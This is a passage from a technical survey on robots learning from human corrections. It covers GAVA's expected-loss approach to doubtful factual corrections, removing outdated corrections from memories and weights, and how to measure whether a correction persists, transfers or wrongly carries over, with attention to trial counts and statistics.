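| How things respond physically | This drawer needs a harder pull | A change of tool, material or contact |
| How far the work has got | Two of the four plates are on the table | A new action or observation, or a reset of the scene |

The survey's main example is a workcell that packs kits of parts. When a new batch starts, the packing order still applies, but the robot has to clear its record of completed steps, or it would leave out parts of the next kit.

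One remark can contain several kinds of lesson. A robot should store "Plates first, and pull that drawer harder" as two entries, because a new gripper affects only the advice about pulling. The survey also distinguishes a remembered object from a remembered place. The target of "put it by the fruit bowl" moves with the bowl if the speaker meant the bowl itself, but not if the speaker meant that corner of the counter.

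These rules work only if the robot notices the event. It can detect a new gripper, but it may have no sign that a person has changed their mind until they object. CRAFT's robot kept following an old rule even after the first objections.

### When the correction is mistaken

Most systems that learn from corrections assume the person is right. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, treat a factual correction as a hypothesis instead. Their method, GAVA, compares the claim with what the robot has already observed, accepting it if the observations confirm it and rejecting it if they contradict it. Otherwise, GAVA picks whichever of four responses has the lowest expected loss.

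In one example, the robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person says that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot hasn't looked there, so it gives the claim a probability π of 0.5.

| Response | Expected loss | Saltshaker example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − π) · C_FA | 0.50 |
| Reject | π · C_TR | 0.50 |
| Ask the person | C_CL, plus the risk of an unhelpful or wrong answer | 0.25 |
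| Look | The cost of looking, if one look settles the question | 0.10 |

C_FA is the loss from accepting a false claim, and C_TR is the loss from rejecting a true one. Both are set to 1 here. C_CL is the loss from asking. The robot goes to the cabinet and finds it closed, so it can't yet tell whether the claim is true. It opens the door, sees a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

Asking is less useful when the person is unreliable. If γ is the probability that an answer settles the question and η the probability that such an answer is correct, asking has an expected loss of

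R_ask = C_CL + (1 − γ) · R_F + γ(1 − η) · [π · C_TR + (1 − π) · C_FA],

where R_F is the smaller of the losses from accepting and rejecting. In their later tests, Cheng and colleagues set C_FA and C_TR to 6 and an action to 1. With π at 0.5, accepting or rejecting without more information has an expected loss of 3, so R_F is 3 and the sum in square brackets is 3 + 3 = 6. If asking costs 1.75, its total is about 2.0 with their most reliable simulated speaker (γ = 0.95, η = 0.98). With the least reliable (γ = 0.45, η = 0.80), it is 1.75 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 0.20 × 6, or about 3.9. Asking the unreliable speaker is therefore worse than guessing, and the robot should look.

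*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a toy model. As a person makes mistakes more often, the robot at first asks for confirmation more often. It then asks less, because the person becomes more likely to fail to confirm a correct command.

GAVA was tested in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation with no people, cameras or physical robots. A program supplied claims about where objects were, half of them false. GAVA judged every claim correctly when checking them all took little effort, as did a method that always checked. A method that accepted every claim was right half the time. The perfect scores depend on the simulation, which lists everything visible in a container once the robot opens it. A real camera could miss a saltshaker behind a plate and lead the robot to reject a true claim.

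Another version of GAVA estimated π from how often each kind of object had been in each kind of place in training data. If π starts at 0.95 for a claim, accepting the claim has an expected loss of only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, so the robot doesn't look. In 340 runs, this version made four wrong decisions, and its average penalty for actions and questions was 0.49 lower than when π started at 0.5. In another 308 runs, it made four wrong decisions, while a rule that used the same estimates without looking or asking made 32. A version that could ask but not look did nearly as well as the full method, and the difference may be due to chance. The results support checking doubtful claims, but they don't establish that looking is better than asking.

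Every method completed every task, including the one that accepted every claim. If the saltshaker wasn't in the cabinet, the robot kept searching, so a false claim only caused a detour. This suggests that a robot should usually defer to the person when doing so would quickly reveal a mistake and do no harm, as opening cabinet 2 would.

CarryOn's instructions take a similar approach. If a user says where an object is, the planner records the location without going to check, but a later plan can use the entry only as a reason to look there, not to grab the object unseen. Otherwise, an unchecked claim could send the robot to the wrong cabinet every day. GAVA's tests end with the task, so they don't measure such repeated errors.

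Yielding is riskier with claims like "that pan is cold". Even if π is 0.95, raising C_FA from 6 to 60 raises the expected loss from accepting to 3, which justifies a check with a loss of 1. If the robot can't measure temperature, it should treat the pan as hot. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor ordering a robot to lift an overloaded crate, where one possible response is for the robot to refuse but offer to fetch a dolly. Similarly, the robot could report that the saltshaker isn't in the cabinet and offer to keep looking, which also lets the person correct it if its camera missed something.

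Observations can't show that a preference is wrong. If someone says "the mugs go in the left cabinet" and all the mugs are in the right one, the person may be describing where the mugs belong. GAVA receives claims that are already in a standard form, so it doesn't have to tell preferences from factual claims. A robot that does should ask what the person meant before rejecting the remark.

### What it takes to undo a correction

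Deleting a line of text takes no training, but other entries may contain the same information. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that a memory system for software agents wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting a user's original message leaves the memories derived from it in place. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six such systems after someone had deleted or corrected an item or a tool had changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available, and over 92% of later actions relied on invalid information.

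Their solution requires a record of which entries the system used to write which others. When an entry becomes invalid, the system withdraws it and everything derived from it, rebuilds what it can from the remaining material, and restores only the items that pass a check. If the record is complete, nothing outdated stays in use. But of the derived items it could try to repair after a correction, the system restored only 45.1% on one benchmark and 33.1% on another.

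The same method applies to code, which a system can rewrite and test in isolation, but a robot's skill also needs a trial on real objects. Keeping old versions lets a system go back, though later improvements may depend on the change being removed. CarryOn saves successive versions of the skills it uses to recover from failed grasps. In one example, it raised the grasp height for a sauce bottle from 66 to 110 millimeters and then lowered it to 105, after which far more attempts succeeded. Returning to the original version would undo both changes.

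Corrections stored in a model's weights are the hardest to remove. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated robots that learned from three scripted users in turn, then tried to remove one user's influence. Because everything was simulated, they could rerun the history without that user to see what the robot should have become. Deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest in one pass gave a different result. Repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order came as close to the correct result as random variation in training allows, so a builder needs to log the order and random seeds of every update.

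This worked when users took full control of the robot. When they nudged it, moving its action 20% to 60% of the way toward their own choice, no method recovered the right behavior. Each recorded nudge included part of the robot's own action, which the removed user had already influenced. OLAF's relabeled actions also add a change to the robot's own action, so verbal corrections stored that way may be similarly hard to undo.

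Further training without the user removed most, but not all, of the habits the robot had learned from them. In one test, the user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall. It initially chose that gap 66 percentage points more often than it should have, and after eight more rounds of training the difference was still 10 points. Training kept replaying the user's old corrections, and deleting them from the data reduced the difference to 1 point. Replaying old data helps a policy keep its skills, but it can also preserve outdated corrections.

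Even when each user had a separate set of added weights, deleting one set cut success on a simulated arm from 76% to 2%, because each set had trained while the others were active and depended on them. The C3PO tests combined sets that had trained separately, which is safer if someone may want to remove one later.

Editing a model's weights can correct a robot's behavior without removing every trace of the training data. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm on 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to release a cup where it would topple. An edit toward the correct movements raised success to 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 after full retraining. But a statistical test could still identify the demonstrations the edit was meant to remove as training data, as reliably as before. That may be acceptable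 to an owner who wants the cup to stay upright, but not to someone who has withdrawn consent for the use of their data.

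## Testing whether a correction lasted, transferred or spread too far

Most of the experiments so far tested the robot only on tasks where its stored corrections should help, so they couldn't detect whether it also applied them where it shouldn't. A fuller test also includes situations where the correction should change nothing.

### One correction and four sets of situations

1. Correct the robot once and log the exact words.
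2. Ask the person who gave the correction to sort a list of later situations into the four sets below, before the robot attempts any of them. Only that person knows what they meant, and once they have seen the robot's choices they may find reasons to excuse them.
3. Clear the working context by ending the conversation and restarting the program. Only the store, or the retrained weights, should survive.
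4. Switch off saving and run all four sets, with the memory full and with it empty. With saving on, a system like MEMO would keep learning during the test.

For "You should open the drawer first," the sets might look like this:

| Set | Example situations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same scissors, the same closed drawer | Persistence |
| Transfer | Tape for a closed cupboard, a spoon for a lidded box | Transfer |
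| Carryover | Scissors that go on top of the cabinet, the same drawer already open | Unwanted carryover |
| Unrelated | Wiping the table, stacking cups | Damage to other skills |

The carryover situations should resemble the corrected one as closely as possible, as C3PO's near-scope prompts do for text. The unrelated tasks reveal other problems, such as forgetting after fine-tuning or stray entries like those that spoiled MEMO's pouring.

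The carryover set needs a stricter definition of success. A robot that opens a drawer for no reason and then puts the scissors on the cabinet has still completed the task, so the builder has to count the unnecessary step as a failure. In CRAFT's robot simulation, Zhang and colleagues scored the movement and the choice separately. In the first run, their scope ladder physically completed 108 of 120 jobs, but only 96 of those met both the hidden rule and the original goal.

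Here is an example with invented numbers. After the correction, success rises from 4 to 9 of 10 in the transfer set and falls from 9 to 6 of 10 in the carryover set. The net gain is two successes, but a study that ran only the transfer set would report five, more than twice as many. Whether the owner is better off depends on the share p of later jobs to which the correction applies. The average change in success per job is

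0.5p − 0.3(1 − p),

which is zero at p = 0.375. If the correction applies to fewer than three jobs in eight, the robot was better before anyone corrected it.

### What to compare the robot with

A rise in success after a correction has several possible explanations, and each comparison removes one of them.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same robot with an empty memory | The later task was easier, or the robot would have managed it anyway |
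| The raw correction, replayed word for word in the prompt | The words were enough, and rewriting them added nothing |
| Relabeling without the user's words | The system could have found the fix from the recording alone |
| A rival method given the same corrections | Any system would improve with this much feedback |

The control with an empty memory matters most and is the easiest to run. ARCHITECT's study included one, but DROC's plan-level test did not. People also get better at wording corrections with practice, so half the participants should start with the full memory and half with the empty one.

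Among the robot studies, the closest check to a word-for-word replay is a test of the Karlsruhe system in which the complaint was saved without the improved transcript. This check suits only policies that read text. For a policy that learns from relabeled episodes, the equivalent check is OLAF's relabeling without the user's words.

Chen and colleagues ran a related check on a benchmark of eight tasks with ten trials each. ARCHITECT succeeded in 65 of 80 trials after up to five rounds of expert corrections, but in only 30 when a vision-language model wrote the corrections. This is good evidence that the person contributed something the model couldn't. The benchmark is weaker as a comparison between systems, because Code as Policies, which had 14 successes, received no corrections.

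Christie and colleagues gave MEMO and the system they compared it with, DROC–V, the same 224 corrections. But people had made those corrections while watching MEMO's robot, so they fit MEMO's mistakes. The alternative is to let people correct each system separately, under the same limits. In CRAFT, every method learned only from the results of its own actions, and the methods that could ask questions had the same limit on how many. This is fairer to the comparison system, although a system that makes more mistakes also collects more feedback.

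### Measures that can hide a loss

DROC is designed to minimize the number of corrections per task, which is close to what an owner cares about. That number also falls if the person loses patience, or if the robot asks a question first and so never needs correcting. Limits on help can distort it too. In MEMO's real-arm tests, a person could give at most five corrections per attempt, and DROC–V averaged 4.6 on the oven task, so it may have needed more help than the average shows.

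Testing the robot without human help separates what it remembers from how well it responds to new corrections. On its own, success without help favors a robot that always acts.

**Wrong actions.** A robot can avoid these by doing nothing, as CRAFT's cautious memory often did. In new scenes it completed 16.9 acceptable actions per 36 jobs and 2.23 wrong ones, while the ladder completed 24.7 and 4.46. If a wrong action cancels c acceptable ones, the scores are

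16.9 − 2.23c for the cautious memory and 24.7 − 4.46c for the ladder,

and they are equal at c ≈ 3.5. Zhang and colleagues set c to 1, which puts the ladder well ahead. Someone whose robot carries hot drinks past a laptop might set it at 10 and prefer the cautious memory.

**Questions asked.** A robot can ask fewer questions by guessing more, so this number means little without the wrong actions beside it.

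A single combined score therefore includes a value judgment, so a study should report the separate counts and let readers make their own. Even two measures of speed can rank the same policies differently. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, compared four robot policies at moving items between bins. The policy ACT ranked third by time taken per item but first by its chance of beating a person's time.

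### How little a few trials can show

Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent VLA papers and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports that with 10 trials, the 95% interval around a success rate near 50% extends about 30 percentage points either way.

Some of the best evidence for transfer has this problem. With skills from the cup task, ARCHITECT's unaided success on the pasta box rose from none of six people to four of the same six. If the library made no difference, each person whose result changed would be as likely to see it get worse as better. The probability that all four changes go the same way is

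2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125,

so chance could easily explain the result. Five changes would give 0.0625. All six people would have had to improve for the result to pass the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop in corrections per trial, measured with the same six people, did pass it (p = 0.036), partly because a count carries more information than a yes or no.

MEMO's lead over DROC–V on the real arm, 22 successes in 25 attempts against 15, is less clear-cut. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). The test assumes the 25 attempts were independent, but they were five attempts at each of five tasks, all using the same store. MEMO did better on all five tasks, and a two-sided sign test across tasks gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five tasks.

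With ten trials per set, the same test on the invented example gives p = 0.057 for the rise from 4 to 9 and p = 0.30 for the fall from 9 to 6. A builder with these results would probably believe the gain and dismiss the harm.

Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty about the true success rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a 95% lower bound of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials. So a robot that ignores a correction in all 20 situations where it shouldn't carry over might still misapply it about one time in six.

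### How many trials a comparison needs

The most useful saving is to test in matched pairs, where the robot faces the same starting layout once with its memory and once without. Let d be the difference in success to detect and ψ the share of pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard formula for the number of pairs is

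n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d².

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands that proposes a test protocol, assumes that the two outcomes will differ in 30% of pairs (ψ = 0.3). Detecting a 20-point difference then takes 57 pairs. That may be too few for VLAs, since about a third of π0.5's paired outcomes changed when Abbas and Seraj reran the same policy. With ψ = 0.5, the formula gives 96.

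| Goal | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| One success rate, to within about 10 points | 100 |
| A 20-point difference, matched pairs | 57 pairs |
| 60% against 70%, unmatched | About 356 per system |
| A 5-point difference, matched pairs | 600 to 1,500 pairs |
| A claim about unseen objects, to within 10 points | 93 objects |

The 356 comes from the usual formula for two independent groups, with the same error rates. The 5-point figure is Arkhangelskiy's, and the others come from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. At 57 pairs per set, testing one correction on all four sets takes 456 trials, or about seven and a half hours at one minute each, not counting time to reset the table. Few laboratories will run that many trials for every correction. A sensible compromise is to run most of them in simulation, if the policy works there, and use the real arm for the transfer and carryover sets.

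Stopping early also helps. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test that a researcher can check after every pair without raising the false-alarm rate. A running total X starts at 1, and after each pair

X ← X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old versions, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method sets before seeing the pair. If X reaches 20, the researcher can stop and conclude that the new version is better, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Apply this to ARCHITECT's six people. Even at the highest stake, ξ = 1, the four improvements double X four times and the two ties leave it alone, so it ends at 16. A fifth improvement would have taken it to 32.

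Scores can also be fractions, so that a robot that grasps the pasta box but drops it at the shelf scores higher than one that never moves. A yes-or-no score treats them the same. When Snyder and colleagues reanalyzed tests on real arms with partial credit and early stopping, they needed about 45% fewer trials than the original 50 per task and policy. In simulation they needed about 70% fewer. Small differences still take many trials to detect. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), an earlier paper on early stopping, tests with few trials generally had little power to detect gaps under 20 points.

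### What counts as one trial

All these calculations assume independent trials, but trials are not independent when a robot learns between them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, notes that when jobs start from the state earlier jobs left behind, the sample size is the number of runs, not jobs. Similarly, if a robot keeps saving corrections throughout a 40-job session, the session is one observation. CRAFT's main studies handle this properly by averaging within each of 150 sites and comparing the sites.

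*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies similar reasoning to new objects, where more attempts with the same object add little evidence about unseen ones. The same should hold for corrections. A hundred trials after "open the drawer first" would measure precisely how well the robot learned that correction, but provide almost no evidence of how well it would learn another. Testing twenty corrections with five trials each would give more evidence of how well the system learns from corrections in general.

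The builder should also repeat the learning step, because a language model may distill the same sentence into a different rule next time, and repeating the fine-tuning will produce a somewhat different policy. The TRI LBM Team (2025) acknowledge in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that their intervals leave out variation between training runs.

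That team, at the Toyota Research Institute, warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". Its procedure is worth copying. For each starting layout, the evaluators ran every policy in random order without knowing which was which, and used an overlay on the camera image to reset the objects between runs. A second group rechecked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the recorded result in 2.3% of those. In a test of corrections, the person scoring shouldn't know whether the memory is full or empty, especially if they gave the correction.

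### What each study tested

In the table, "related" means a task that closely resembles the corrected one, "demo" means individual demonstrations without success rates, and a dash means the study didn't set out to test this. For GPL and LMPC, skill at using corrections carried over, rather than a particular correction.

| Study | New layout | New object | New task | Simulation to real | New robot | Correction should not apply |
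|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROC, Zha and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Related | – | – | – |
| Karlsruhe system, Bärmann and colleagues | Yes | Demo | Demo | – | – | Demo |
| MEMO, Christie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Related | Yes | – | – |
| ARCHITECT, Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Related | – | – | – |
| OLAF, Liu and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – |
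| CoachSI, Tao and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Weight editing, Abbas and Seraj | Yes | – | Related | – | – | Unrelated tasks |
| CorrectVLA, Kwon and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Attempts that needed no help |
| GPL, Co-Reyes and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| LMPC, Liang and colleagues | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| FLEX, Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Users' ratings |
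| OopsieRecover, Bahety and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| CRAFT, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| CarryOn, Wang and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – | Another user's habits |
| C3PO, Stephan and colleagues (text only) | – | – | New requests | – | – | Yes |
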